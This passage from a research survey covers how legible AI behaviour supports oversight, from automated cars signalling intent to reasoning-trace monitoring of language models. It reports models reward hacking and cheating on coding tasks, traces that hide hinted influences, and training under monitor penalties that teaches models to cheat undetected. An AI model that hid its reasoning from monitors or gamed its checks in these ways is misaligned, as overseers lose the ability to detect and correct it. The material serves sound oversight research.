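The acceleration a is negative when the car brakes. At constant speed the rate is −1, since the time gap shrinks by one second per second. If the car brakes steadily so that it stops exactly at the pedestrian, the rate is −½, so the gap keeps shrinking until the car has almost stopped. For the gap to grow, the car must brake harder than v²/d, which is twice the deceleration it needs to stop in time. A car traveling at 10 m/s, 40 meters from the pedestrian, must brake at more than 2.5 m/s² for the gap to grow, but needs only 1.25 m/s² to stop in time.

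The pedestrian looks at the car once a second, and each time the chance of crossing depends on the gap and its rate of change. The planner generates many speed profiles, predicts the pedestrian's response to each and chooses the one with the lowest joint cost, which includes the passengers' comfort, the car's progress and the pedestrian's expected waiting time. The table shows the results for a car that starts at 10 m/s, with percentages calculated from the printed formulas.

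| Distance | Time gap | Chance of crossing at first look, at constant speed | Chosen behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 3 s | 8% | Keep the same speed |
| 40 m | 4 s | 17% | Brake until the gap grows |
| 90 m | 9 s | 65% | Speed up slightly |

Extra braking is useful only in the middle case, where the car has room to yield but the pedestrian wouldn't otherwise notice. At 90 meters it would add nothing, because the pedestrian will probably cross anyway; Amann and colleagues put the initial chance of crossing there at about 75%. At 30 meters, steady braking to a stop would raise the chance of crossing at the first look only from 8% to 11%. A strong but brief slowdown was the worst option, since it delayed the car and made the ride less comfortable without making the pedestrian much more likely to cross.

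The decision not to yield at 30 meters depends on the weights that Amann and colleagues chose. By their formulas, the pedestrian also has about a 15% chance of stepping out before a car at constant speed has passed. The joint cost has no term for a collision, so a real car would need a separate safeguard. They based the pedestrian model on earlier studies of people crossing roads but tested the planner only in simulation.

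### Declaring an intent

A car can also state its intent outright. In *Intent-Aware Autonomous Driving* (Mahajan and Zhang, 2023), a car on the highway sends a message to an automated car that is about to merge from a ramp. The message lists the actions that the sender will limit itself to. There are four possible messages: hold course, change to the left lane, speed up or slow down. The sender has to do what it declared, but the message doesn't include the timing.

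Fixed rules controlled the sender. Mahajan and Zhang trained the merging car by reinforcement learning with a deep Q-network, rewarding speed, safe gaps and a quick merge. They trained five policies with the messages and five without, and the sender behaved the same way in both conditions.

The policies that received the messages all merged without crashing, and they earned more reward on average than those without messages in all ten test cases. When the sender declared that it would slow down, the merging car learned to go in front of it at full speed, but without the message it slowed down and merged behind. Of the five policies without messages, one crashed when the sender held its course, and one or two crashed when it slowed down, depending on where. These crash counts are small, but the drop in reward was large, with an average of 2.74 with messages and −0.12 without when the sender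 slowed down late.

The comparison doesn't show that messages are better than legible driving, because the sender never moved in a way meant to reveal its plan. The merging car also saw only current positions and speeds, so it couldn't infer anything from the sender's earlier motion.

A declaration of intent arrives before the first move, whereas evidence from movement builds up slowly. But a declaration is as easy to fake as any other text, so it is useful only if the sender does what it declared. Mahajan and Zhang guarantee this by writing compliance into the sender's rules. They assign each declaration at random and leave letting the sender choose one to future work.

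Compliance also prevents the sender from adapting, so Fang and colleagues let the car change its message. In their system, a language model estimates the other driver's style and writes a short message for a display on the outside of the car. In one test with a human driver, the car displayed that it would slow down. The driver stopped anyway and said so aloud, so the car displayed that it would speed up, and then did. Reversing the message avoided a deadlock, but it means the display shows a proposal rather than a commitment. The language model is also too slow to control the car, needing 2.6 seconds per decision in their tests, so a separate program picks the action from a database of similar past situations. That program takes the displayed message into account, but nothing guarantees that the action will match it.

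Of these methods, only Mahajan and Zhang's uses reinforcement learning to train a car, and it trains the car that receives the signal. None of these studies tested an expressive automated car on a public road, and the public-road recordings show human drivers.

| Work | Source of the behavior | Test setting |
|---|---|---|
| Brüdigam and colleagues | Planning | One simulated highway scenario |
| Liu and colleagues | Planning, with a reward from inverse reinforcement learning | Recorded traffic; simulator with 14 drivers |
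| Li and colleagues | Inverse reinforcement learning | Recorded traffic; simulator with 10 drivers |
| Amann and colleagues | Planning | Simulation |
| Mahajan and Zhang | Fixed rules for the sender, reinforcement learning for the receiver | Simulation |
| Fang and colleagues | Language model and stored actions | Simulation; test site in Shanghai |
| Lee and colleagues | Scripted movements | Virtual reality with 14 participants |

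### When a signal becomes pressure

Lee and colleagues tested how people respond to such signals. Participants sat in a virtual car in dense traffic, 20 meters behind the car in front, while a car in the next lane signaled a request to move into that gap. The other car either used only its turn signal or did one of three things before turning it on: tilted its body, moved 0.75 meters toward the participant's lane, or slowed to line up with the gap. Participants pressed a button if they wanted to let it in.

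| Request | Let the car in |
|---|---|
| Lateral movement, then turn signal | 100% |
| Turn signal alone | 53.8% |
| Tilting, then turn signal | 46.1% |
| Lining up with the gap, then turn signal | 46.1% |
| No request | 0% |

Participants also rated lateral movement as the clearest request and the one they were most willing to grant, but they rated it the most aggressive too. One participant felt angry that the car was trying to enter too small a gap, and others felt unsafe.

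The percentages fit 13 responses per condition better than 14 (7 of 13 is 53.8%), so the turn signal and the two weaker movements differ by one person's response. The result for lateral movement is much harder to attribute to chance. That movement may have seemed aggressive partly because of its size. Lee and colleagues chose 0.75 meters to make it visible, although drivers in earlier research had rated 0.5 meters as more cooperative. The participants weren't steering or braking, so the study can't show how they would have reacted on a road.

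A driver might let a car in because its intention is clear or because refusing seems dangerous. A turn signal informs the other driver and leaves the choice open, but a car that has already moved most of a meter toward the lane also makes refusing riskier. One participant said she would let in an automated car more often than a human-driven one, because the automated car wouldn't be able to recognize that she didn't want to let it in. A designer who counts successful lane changes would include hers.

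Planners can learn to exploit this. Brüdigam and colleagues criticize earlier methods in which a car cuts in front of people to learn how attentive they are, or takes advantage of a learned model of how they will respond. Li and colleagues note that a planner may become aggressive if it assumes the other driver only reacts. When they replaced their inquiry term with one that rewarded the largest possible difference between responses, the model of one driver caused a collision. Their original term averages over all the preferences the other driver might have, so extreme but unlikely preferences have less influence.

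Fang and colleagues saw similar behavior when they tested Dilu, an earlier driving system based on a language model, at a simulated intersection. Dilu accelerated in almost every encounter and forced other cars to brake, so other drivers would have had little trouble predicting what it would do. It was the fastest system they tested, at 4.9 m/s compared with 4.0 m/s for their own, but 11% of its encounters were dangerous, compared with 1% for theirs.

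A legibility reward does not prevent this kind of driving, because it rewards a correct belief however the car produces it. In the intersection example of Miura and Zilberstein, speeding up makes it clear that a driver won't yield. Whether a signal imposes on others depends partly on who bears the burden. A car that brakes early for a pedestrian or drops back to let another car pass gives up its own time, while a car that pushes into a small gap puts most of the burden on the driver behind. Brüdigam and colleagues have their car abandon an overtaking maneuver if the other driver insists on going first, so that driver can refuse, provided the car can recognize a refusal.

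## Controlled tests of whether reasoning traces reveal what drives an answer

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons to expect a language model's reasoning trace to be informative. Some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning, and models often write out their plans even when they don't need to.

The argument about hard tasks depends on the design of the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. A transformer produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token, information moves up through a fixed number of layers. What an upper layer computes can reach a lower layer only through the token the model writes. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps a model can do in sequence without writing, and a longer chain of steps has to pass through the text.

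Even so, a reader may not learn what matters from the trace. The model could use words in ways that nobody else can decode, although Korbak and colleagues think training on human writing makes this unlikely in current models. The trace could also include the difficult part of the task but omit the part an overseer cares about, because some harmful actions need little reasoning. An agent might need pages of reasoning to repair a program but none to decide to delete a log file. As models become able to do more without writing out their reasoning, fewer tasks will require a trace.

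The other argument depends on models' tendency to write out their intentions. Models have written "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their traces before doing so. Developers mostly train reasoning models on whether the final answer is right, which does not directly reward making the trace look harmless. But the tendency can change. A model might skip steps if long traces are penalized, or leave things out if it learns that someone is reading. When a model doesn't need its trace to complete a task, a harmless-looking trace is weak evidence that the model is safe.

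### Faithfulness and monitorability

Unlike faithfulness, monitorability depends on who reads the trace and what they look for. A model could explain exactly why its code is unsafe, but in terms that no available monitor can follow. The trace would be faithful, but the flaw would be hard to monitor. Another model could invent a reason for editing a test file but still mention the edit, and a monitor looking for edited tests would catch it.

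Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, looked for both situations in real models. In one study, three models analyzed code for vulnerabilities. In one of the models, DeepSeek-14B, the researchers found a direction in the activations that tracked whether the trace identified a vulnerability. Neutralizing that direction changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 cases for random directions. It also removed the claim of a vulnerability from 13 of the 27 traces that had contained one. This suggests that the stated step had some connection to the answer, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.051 for the verdicts and 0.034 for the claims).

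A jury of three OpenAI models then graded each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer, but its grades for DeepSeek-14B were right only 42% of the time. Grading every analysis as correct would have been right 53% of the time. Across the three models it graded, the jury recognized only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. It accepted one in which null characters hidden in a string supposedly cause an overflow, although all the functions involved stop reading at the same null character. Two people who graded the same material agreed moderately well, so the jury could probably have done better with it.

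In the other study, Li and colleagues told DeepSeek-14B that an expert endorsed a wrong answer. A GPT-5.4 monitor reviewed 22 cases and correctly identified the 11 in which the model had switched to that answer. But the monitor was also given the correct answers, and a program that only compared them with the model's answers would also have scored perfectly. The monitor's success therefore doesn't show that the traces were faithful. Seven attempts to find a specific place in the model where the expert's opinion took effect all failed, but this doesn't show that the traces were unfaithful.

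### Adding an influence and looking for it in the trace

Researchers can't directly observe what causes a model's answer, so they introduce a possible cause themselves. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue added, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. They keep only the cases where the model switches to the cued answer. A second language model judges whether the reasoning trace in each of these cases says that the cue affected the answer, and merely repeating the cue doesn't count.

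According to Chua and Evans, Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models such as GPT-3.5 failed this kind of test by arguing plausibly for the cued answer without mentioning the cue. Chua and Evans tested whether the first reasoning models did better. The table shows how often the traces described each cue's influence.

| Cue | QwQ-32B-Preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best non-reasoning model |
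|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside the cued option, as in earlier examples | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for the cued option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as if the model had given it | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning counterpart of DeepSeek-R1, described the professor's influence only 7% of the time. The reasoning models were clearly better, but their rates varied so much between cues that no single figure can represent a model's faithfulness. When the cue was a user asking "Are you sure?", every model's rate was close to zero.

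Researchers can also intervene on the trace. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut traces off after each sentence and asked the model to answer immediately. If the answer stopped changing halfway through, the model had probably settled on it before writing the rest. They warn that such a trace might still be faithful, since a model can describe its reasons accurately after the fact. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, predicted a model's final answer using probes, small programs that read its activations, and found models that kept writing out reasoning without disclosing that they were already strongly confident.

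Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests do not distinguish an unfaithful trace from an incomplete one. In their tests of three small models, at least 80% of traces did not mention the hint. Yet replacing such a trace with an ellipsis often changed the answer (in up to 60% of cases for one model), so the model had been using the text. They also found that hints affected answers partly by changing the reasoning the model wrote, even when the trace never mentioned the hint.

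Their other evidence is less convincing. They sampled many traces for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of 16 would mention the hint. For one model and the professor hint, this was close to 90%, which they interpret as a sign that the traces are incomplete rather than unfaithful. But a model would also reach 90% if it mentioned the hint in only 13% of its traces for every question, because 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.9. An overseer normally has one trace for each action, so the 13% is the relevant figure for monitoring, whether the other traces are unfaithful or merely incomplete.

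### Three types of test and one score

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, December 2025) extended these experiments into a large set of tests. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) describes the three types of test. In an intervention test, the monitor judges whether a change to the prompt affected the model's behavior, as in the hint experiments. In a process test, the monitor judges whether the steps needed for a solution appear in the trace, for example whether the model used a particular theorem. In an outcome-property test, the monitor judges a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

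Scoring an intervention test must account for the fact that a model sometimes gives the hinted answer for other reasons. Suppose it gives that answer in 40% of runs with the hint and 10% without. At least 30 of every 40 hinted answers, or 75%, can then be attributed to the hint. If 60% of the traces for hinted answers acknowledge the hint, the sensitivity is 0.60/0.75, or 0.8. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) derive this measure in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, and Guan and colleagues also use it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues point out that the 75% is a minimum. The hint may also have influenced some answers that the model would have given anyway, so a score of 1 doesn't prove that the traces reveal every influence.

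A monitor could catch every case by raising an alarm every time, so Guan and colleagues also count false alarms. Duzan and Cooper Stickland give the combined score as

score = hits × √(N₁ × N₀)

Here "hits" is the share of influenced cases that the monitor catches. N₁ is how often it correctly doesn't flag a case where the influence was in the prompt but the behavior didn't change, and N₀ is how often it correctly doesn't flag a case where the influence was never in the prompt. Because N₁ and N₀ are multiplied, a monitor can't make up for many mistakes on the harder cases by doing well on the easy ones.

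The score is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0 for one that always raises an alarm, but intermediate scores can be misleading. A monitor that flipped a coin would score 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5). One that caught 16% of influenced cases and almost never raised a false alarm would score only 0.16, although an overseer would learn far more from its alarms.

Guan and colleagues reported overall scores of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 for frontier reasoning models and found that longer traces tend to be easier to monitor. Earlier work by Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025), which Duzan and Cooper Stickland cite, also found that monitors did better when they read traces than when they saw only actions. Those monitors looked for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is graded.

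### What the trace adds to the answer

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) allows a rough comparison of what a monitor could find in the answer, the trace, or both. Young gave 12 open-weight models (models anyone can download) multiple-choice questions with misleading hints and collected 10,506 cases in which a model gave the hinted wrong answer. A program then searched the trace and the answer separately for words related to the hint.

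| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of the 10,506 cases |
|---|---|
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A monitor would find a mention of the hint in 33% of cases if it searched only the answers and in 88% if it searched only the traces. Searching the answers as well as the traces would add half a percentage point. The benefit of reading the trace depends heavily on the model. The share of cases with a mention only in the trace ranged from 20% for Qwen3.5-27B to 95% for Step-3.5-Flash. For GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of the traces contained a hint-related word, but none of the 819 answers did.

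Much of this gap may come from the format of the answers. Young found that the models with the largest gaps usually answered with a single letter, which leaves no room for an explanation. Other answers were misleading. In one case, DeepSeek-R1's trace included a medical reason to choose option B, but its answer was the hinted option, D, supported by a mechanism absent from the trace.

A trace can also contain a matching word without acknowledging an influence. The search terms included "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can easily appear for other reasons in a trace thousands of words long. Young's definition of an influenced case didn't require that the model would have answered differently without the hint, so some of the 11.8% may be ordinary mistakes.

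Results depend heavily on how faithfulness is measured. In a companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), Young found hint-related words in 95.5% of DeepSeek-R1's traces, but a language-model judge rated only 74.8% of its responses faithful. Chua and Evans, using different questions and a strict judge, got 59% when the hint was a professor's opinion. Differences this large between studies are therefore poor evidence that one model's traces reveal the influences on its answers more reliably than another's.

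### Influences that the prompt doesn't tell the model to hide

In many monitoring tests, the prompt tells the model to do something secretly. Duzan and Cooper Stickland suspected that this makes monitoring easier, because the instruction can appear in the trace. They wrote each test item in two forms. In the implicit form, a user choosing between two airlines might mention in passing that one has a poor labor record. In the explicit form, the user tells the model to base its choice on that detail and not to mention it.

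Duzan and Cooper Stickland ran the test on seven reasoning models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-4.7, Grok 3 Mini and gpt-oss-120b. A GPT-5 monitor read the traces. The table shows how often the monitor detected the influence when the detail had changed the model's behavior. Two of the conditions added a system prompt, a standing instruction from the developer. One kind told the model to stay on topic, and the other put more pressure on it to conceal the influence.

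| Task | Implicit | Implicit, told to stay on topic | Explicit | Explicit, more pressure to conceal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two everyday options | 16% | 5% | 62% | 52% |
| Rating essays, poems, job candidates or medical urgency | 57% | 25% | 68% | 17% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions, with a pattern in the example answers | 19% | not tested | 60% | 49% |
| Choosing a software library | 93% | 57% | 94% | 69% |

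The multiple-choice average combines very different results across models. The monitor detected the pattern's influence in 75% of Grok 3 Mini's switched answers, but in an average of only 5% for the other six models. For the everyday choices, a reminder to focus on practical matters cut detection to 5% but hardly reduced how often the models switched. A developer who added such a reminder to reduce bias could end up with a model that is almost as biased but harder to monitor.

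The monitor was told exactly which detail to look for, an advantage few overseers would have. The misses also don't seem to result from using a weak monitor. When Duzan and Cooper Stickland added two other judge models and two other sets of instructions, at least one of the five monitors detected the influence in 27% of the implicit everyday choices, compared with 88% of the explicit ones.

For the three Claude models, the monitor received only a summary of the trace, which may leave out passing remarks, because Anthropic's interface doesn't provide the original. The Claude results therefore show what an outside customer could detect and are weaker evidence of what the models wrote. But summaries can't fully explain the low detection rates, because detection on the multiple-choice questions was also close to zero for Kimi, GLM and gpt-oss, whose full traces the monitor received.

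In some of the missed cases, the model may have switched its answer by chance. A model's usual choice between two everyday options had to appear in at least four of five trial runs, which leaves room for occasional random switches. If a model switched 10% of the time without the added detail and 40% with it, a quarter of its switches would be due to chance, and even a perfect monitor should detect no more than about 75% of the switches. This would matter for a detection rate of 70%, but it cannot explain a rate of 16%.

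False alarms narrow the gap between the implicit and explicit forms. In the explicit everyday choices, the monitor also raised an alarm in 39% of the cases where the model had kept its original choice, because those traces often discussed the instruction anyway. The combined score for everyday choices was still higher for the explicit form (0.49) than for the implicit one (0.16). For ratings, the scores were almost identical (0.50 explicit, 0.49 implicit), so the explicit form's higher detection rate brought no real improvement.

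### Influences on answers that need a trace

If the argument about hard tasks is right, these failures should disappear once the model has to reason in writing. Duzan and Cooper Stickland tested this by splitting the detail into a chain of facts about who owns whom. The model had to follow 6 ownership links to connect an airline with a labor violation. Sonnet and Opus could follow 6 links without writing out their reasoning, so their chains had 15. Detection on everyday choices rose from 12% to 51%. It rose from 6% to 76% for Opus, but only from 31% to 33% for Grok 3 Mini.

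The monitor still missed about half the cases, but the models may not always have needed the trace. Without reasoning, Sonnet and Opus correctly answered 50–62% of test questions about the 15-link chains, compared with 25% by guessing. Duzan and Cooper Stickland assumed, without checking, that 6 links were enough to make the trace necessary for gpt-oss-120b and Grok 3 Mini.

Bürger and colleagues gave a model descriptions of patients who each had one of ten thyroid conditions. They kept only the patients for whom the model had less than a 1% chance of naming the right condition without a reasoning trace. They generated at least a thousand traces with a given detail in the description and as many without it. Among patients for whom the detail raised accuracy by more than 8 percentage points, the patient's sex affected at least 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers, and a field labeled "query on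 thyroxine" affected at least 24%. These two details almost never appeared as reasons in the traces.

One possible explanation is that the model needed the trace for other parts of the diagnosis and considered the patient's sex only at the end, without writing about it. To test this, Bürger and colleagues took traces written without the detail and found where the model had settled on an answer. They added the detail to the prompt, kept the trace up to that point unchanged, and made the model answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine field, so most of the influence must have worked by changing what the model wrote. The patient's sex could do this by slightly affecting many steps, such as which diagnosis comes up first, without ever being mentioned in the trace.

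So a model can depend on its trace, and the influence can pass through that trace, without a reader being able to see the influence. Bürger and colleagues suggest that a trace becomes reliable only when the model has to spend many consecutive steps on the influence itself. That would fit both the ownership chains and earlier experiments by Emmons and colleagues (2025), who found almost perfect monitorability on tasks that required written reasoning about what the monitor was looking for. Nobody has yet measured how many steps are required.

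The tests used fairly small models, with at most 31 billion parameters, and a diagnosis can legitimately depend on a patient's sex. A plan to sabotage a project would probably take more deliberate reasoning than a slight preference for one diagnosis. The result is more worrying for faults that resemble a bias, such as an agent's slight but consistent preference for its developer's products.

### Monitors that know the right answer

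A monitor that seems to check a model's reasoning may mostly be checking its conclusion. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) separated the two using 237 solutions to physics problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the solutions in numbered steps. Physicists and language models then checked each solution for errors and located the first one. Of the solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite an error in the steps.

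Yeadon and colleagues had eight monitors read the solutions, with and without being given the correct answer. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions a monitor flags and the share of sound solutions it passes. Giving the monitors the correct answer raised balanced accuracy from 0.64 to 0.80, but a program that flagged every solution with a wrong answer, without reading the reasoning, would have scored 0.89.

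The monitors found more errors only in solutions with wrong answers, where detection rose by 30 percentage points. When the answer was right but the reasoning contained an error, detection fell by 8 points (95% confidence interval from a fall of 20 to a rise of 3). There is no evidence that the correct answer helped the monitors find these hidden errors, but 24 solutions are too few to show that it made them worse.

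Yeadon and colleagues then kept the solutions fixed and gave seven of the monitors false reference answers. When the false answer matched the conclusion of a flawed solution, the monitors flagged 66 percentage points fewer of those solutions than when they had the true answer, and 39 points fewer than when they had no reference answer. When the false answer conflicted with a sound solution, flagging rose by 58 points. In 83% of the new flags, the monitors reported an error in the middle of the solution, although the reasoning contained none.

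These were ordinary mistakes, and only 2 of the 24 hidden errors undermined the argument for the final answer. Still, a harmful action can go unnoticed in the same way. If an agent completes its task but also does something it shouldn't, a monitor that relies on whether the task succeeded may approve everything the agent did. This is a reason to be cautious about the expert-endorsement study by Li and colleagues, in which the monitor also had the correct answers.

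### Looking for an influence nobody has named

All these experiments depend on someone knowing which influence to look for. The experimenter chooses the influence and can compare the model's behavior with and without it. An overseer of a working agent sees only the behavior that occurred, and often has no version of the prompt without the troublesome detail for comparison.

An overseer could give the monitor a list of possible influences, but every item adds a chance of a false alarm. In Duzan and Cooper Stickland's tests on everyday choices, the monitor wrongly reported an influence in 0.6% of the traces where the detail it was looking for was not in the prompt. If an overseer checked each trace for 100 possible influences, and the errors were independent, about 45% of harmless traces would set off at least one alarm. Korbak and colleagues note that frequent false alarms can be acceptable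 when it is easy to have the model try again. They are much harder to accept when a person has to investigate each one. The list may also omit the aim that matters, as with the robots whose real goal was not among the observer's candidates.

Even when the influence is known, repeated runs show only how often it must have changed the answer. Bürger and colleagues point out that they cannot tell which individual answers it changed. They also cannot identify answers it did not affect, so a model that listed every detail of the prompt as a reason would get a perfect score on their measure, even though that list would be useless to an overseer.

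Outcome-property tests are closer to an overseer's task, because a monitor can look for cheating without knowing what prompted it. But someone still has to decide in advance what counts as cheating, and the test needs a model that misbehaves. Duzan and Cooper Stickland note that the encouraging results mostly come from well-behaved models whose prompts told them to act deceptively. They recommend testing models whose bad aims come from training, since these would have no instruction to repeat in their traces.

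## Training experiments that reward readable reasoning

A designer can make a maze agent readable by adding a term to its reward, because the designer assigns the agent's goal and can check whether each move points to it. The same approach might work for a language model's reasoning, but nobody has a comparable record of why a model gave an answer. Researchers have instead rewarded things they can measure, such as whether a weaker model can check the reasoning or whether the reasoning predicts what the model does next.

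### Solutions that a weaker model can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school math and at first rewarded only correct answers. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on the heavily optimized solutions as on less optimized ones.

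To keep the solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues set up a game between a large prover model and a verifier model with about a thousandth of its pretraining compute. In each round, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover is then rewarded for solutions that convince the verifier, which must be correct when it plays a "helpful" role and incorrect when it plays a "sneaky" one. The sneaky solutions are added to the verifier's training data for the next round, so the prover can't rely on the same trick for long.

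Over the rounds, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately, until they did as well as they had on the original model's solutions. No person took part in the training, so the two models could have developed private conventions, as the Hanabi programs did. Both models restarted from their initial versions every round and had first learned from human-written math, which probably made such conventions less likely. The sneaky prover's errors also became harder for people to spot, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

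When the verifier was much smaller than the prover, with a ten-thousandth of its compute, training was unstable and produced weak, unclear solutions. When the two were the same size, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused both failures.

Training for readability also reduced accuracy, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The helpful prover improved about half as much as the model trained only for correctness. The reward may explain part of this gap. When the verifier scores a solution above the batch average, the helpful prover's reward is the margin over that average if the solution is correct, and the negative of that margin if it is incorrect. Any solution below the average gets −1, whether it is right or wrong. An incorrect solution half a point above the average therefore gets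 −0.5, which is better than the −1 for a correct solution scored below the average. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went worse. They suspect that the two prover roles then developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the math.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the legibility tax by dividing the work between two models. The solver learns only to get the right answer. The translator rewrites the solution in a form that a small verifier can check, and must keep the solver's answer. It loses reward if it makes a wrong answer convincing. On a set of math problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%. A single prover trained in roughly the original way reached only 22.3%, but Kim and Lee note that it had no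 chance to reason before writing its proof, which may account for much of the gap. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

These games make answers easier to verify, but a verifiable answer doesn't necessarily show how the model reached it. Kirchner and colleagues point out that a reader can check a legible solution without knowing how the prover reasoned. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, so the translator could support that answer with an argument the solver never used. This is harmless in arithmetic, where an answer is right or wrong however it was produced. But an overseer who wants to know what goal an agent is pursuing needs more than a valid argument for its last action.

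### Penalizing what a monitor sees

Developers could also have a monitor read each trace during training and penalize the model for signs of misbehavior. Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025) found that this penalty can remove the signs from the trace without stopping the misbehavior.

Suppose cheating on a coding task earns a reward of 1, an honest attempt earns 0.3 on average because it often fails, and the agent loses 0.5 if a monitor finds cheating in its trace. Cheating openly then earns 0.5, which is still more than an honest attempt earns, and cheating undetected earns the full 1. A larger penalty could make honesty more rewarding than open cheating, but it would not reduce the reward for undetected cheating.

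One proposed safeguard is to hide the trace from graders and grade only the output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that traces can become less informative even then. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking traces too. A safe-looking trace can also make a safe-looking answer more likely, because each word a model writes depends on the words before it. Rewarding the answer then reinforces the trace. The paper introduces a countermeasure for each effect, and using both gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training.

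Even a routine training setting such as a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its earlier behavior, may affect whether its reasoning traces match its actions. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of UK AISI, compared two runs in which models learned to exploit flaws in a coding environment, one with the penalty and one without. Only the model trained without it wrote traces that matched what it did. Two runs are weak evidence, but the effect is plausible because the penalty also discourages kinds of traces that the original model seldom wrote, such as an open plan to cheat.

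*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can make traces more monitorable without anyone intending it. The gains were negligible when the training tasks were very hard, and allowing longer traces during training could reduce these gains even when it improved performance.

### What a trace has to contain

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, worked out what a trace must contain for a monitor to benefit from it. In their setup, a model reads a prompt X, writes a trace Z and produces an output O. An overseer wants to know some property Y of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. Let δ be the accuracy an ideal monitor gains by reading the trace as well as the prompt. Then

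0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X))

The mutual information is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the trace carries 0.02 nats of information about the property, even an ideal monitor can gain at most 20 percentage points. At 0.5 nats, the limit reaches 100 points and no longer restricts the gain.

An overseer often can't say in advance which property will matter, so Anwar and colleagues consider the information that the trace carries about the whole output. It has two parts:

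I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The first part concerns the property, and the second concerns everything else about the output. Suppose a program has an even chance of cheating and, independently, an even chance of using a loop rather than recursion. A trace that reveals only whether the program uses a loop or recursion carries one bit about the program and none about cheating. So a trace must be informative about the output to help a monitor, but an informative trace may still leave out what the overseer needs.

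Real monitors do worse than the ideal one, either because they misjudge what the model will do after a given trace or because they wouldn't recognize the property even if they saw the output. A copy of the model avoids the first error, since it would continue the trace in the same way. But it could read a code that nobody else understands, so its success wouldn't show that a person could follow the traces.

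Anwar and colleagues then rewarded this information in three settings where a model could cheat: programming, mathematics, and translating theorems into Lean, a language for formal proofs. In mathematics and Lean, traces became misleading even when the reward depended only on the task. Adding a reward for satisfying a monitor made the problem worse in all three settings. When they also added the information reward, the model gradually stopped cheating in programming and never started in mathematics. In Lean, it cheated less but did not stop.

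A judge model rated the final traces from 0 to 4 for ease of reading and for completeness, meaning how much of the reasoning behind the output they contained. Every condition scored above 3.9 for ease of reading, even when the traces omitted most of the reasoning. The programming traces scored 0.8 for completeness with the task reward alone, 1.7 with the monitor reward added, and 2.6 with the information reward as well.

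### Rewarding traces that predict the output

In those experiments, the information reward had to counteract other rewards. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, instead use it as a separate stage of training, with no task reward, no labels for good or bad behavior, and no feedback from a monitor. For each prompt x, the model produces n traces and an output after each. The reward for trace z_i and its output o_i is

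r_i = (1/|o_i|) · [log π(o_i | x, z_i) − log((1/n) Σ_k π(o_i | x, z_k))]

where π(o | x, z) is the probability of the output after that prompt and trace, and |o_i| is the output's length. The formula compares how probable the output was after its own trace with how probable it would have been, on average, after all the traces in the group.

Suppose a model writes four traces, and one output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after the others. The average is 0.25, so the trace's reward is log₂(0.8/0.25), or 1.68 bits, before dividing by length. The maximum with four traces is 2 bits. If the output were equally likely after all four, the reward would be zero, because reading the trace wouldn't help anyone predict the output.

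Anwar and colleagues cap the reward at the 75th percentile of each group, because a high average could still include some very uninformative traces. With the cap, the most informative quarter of the traces all earn the same reward, and training concentrates on the rest.

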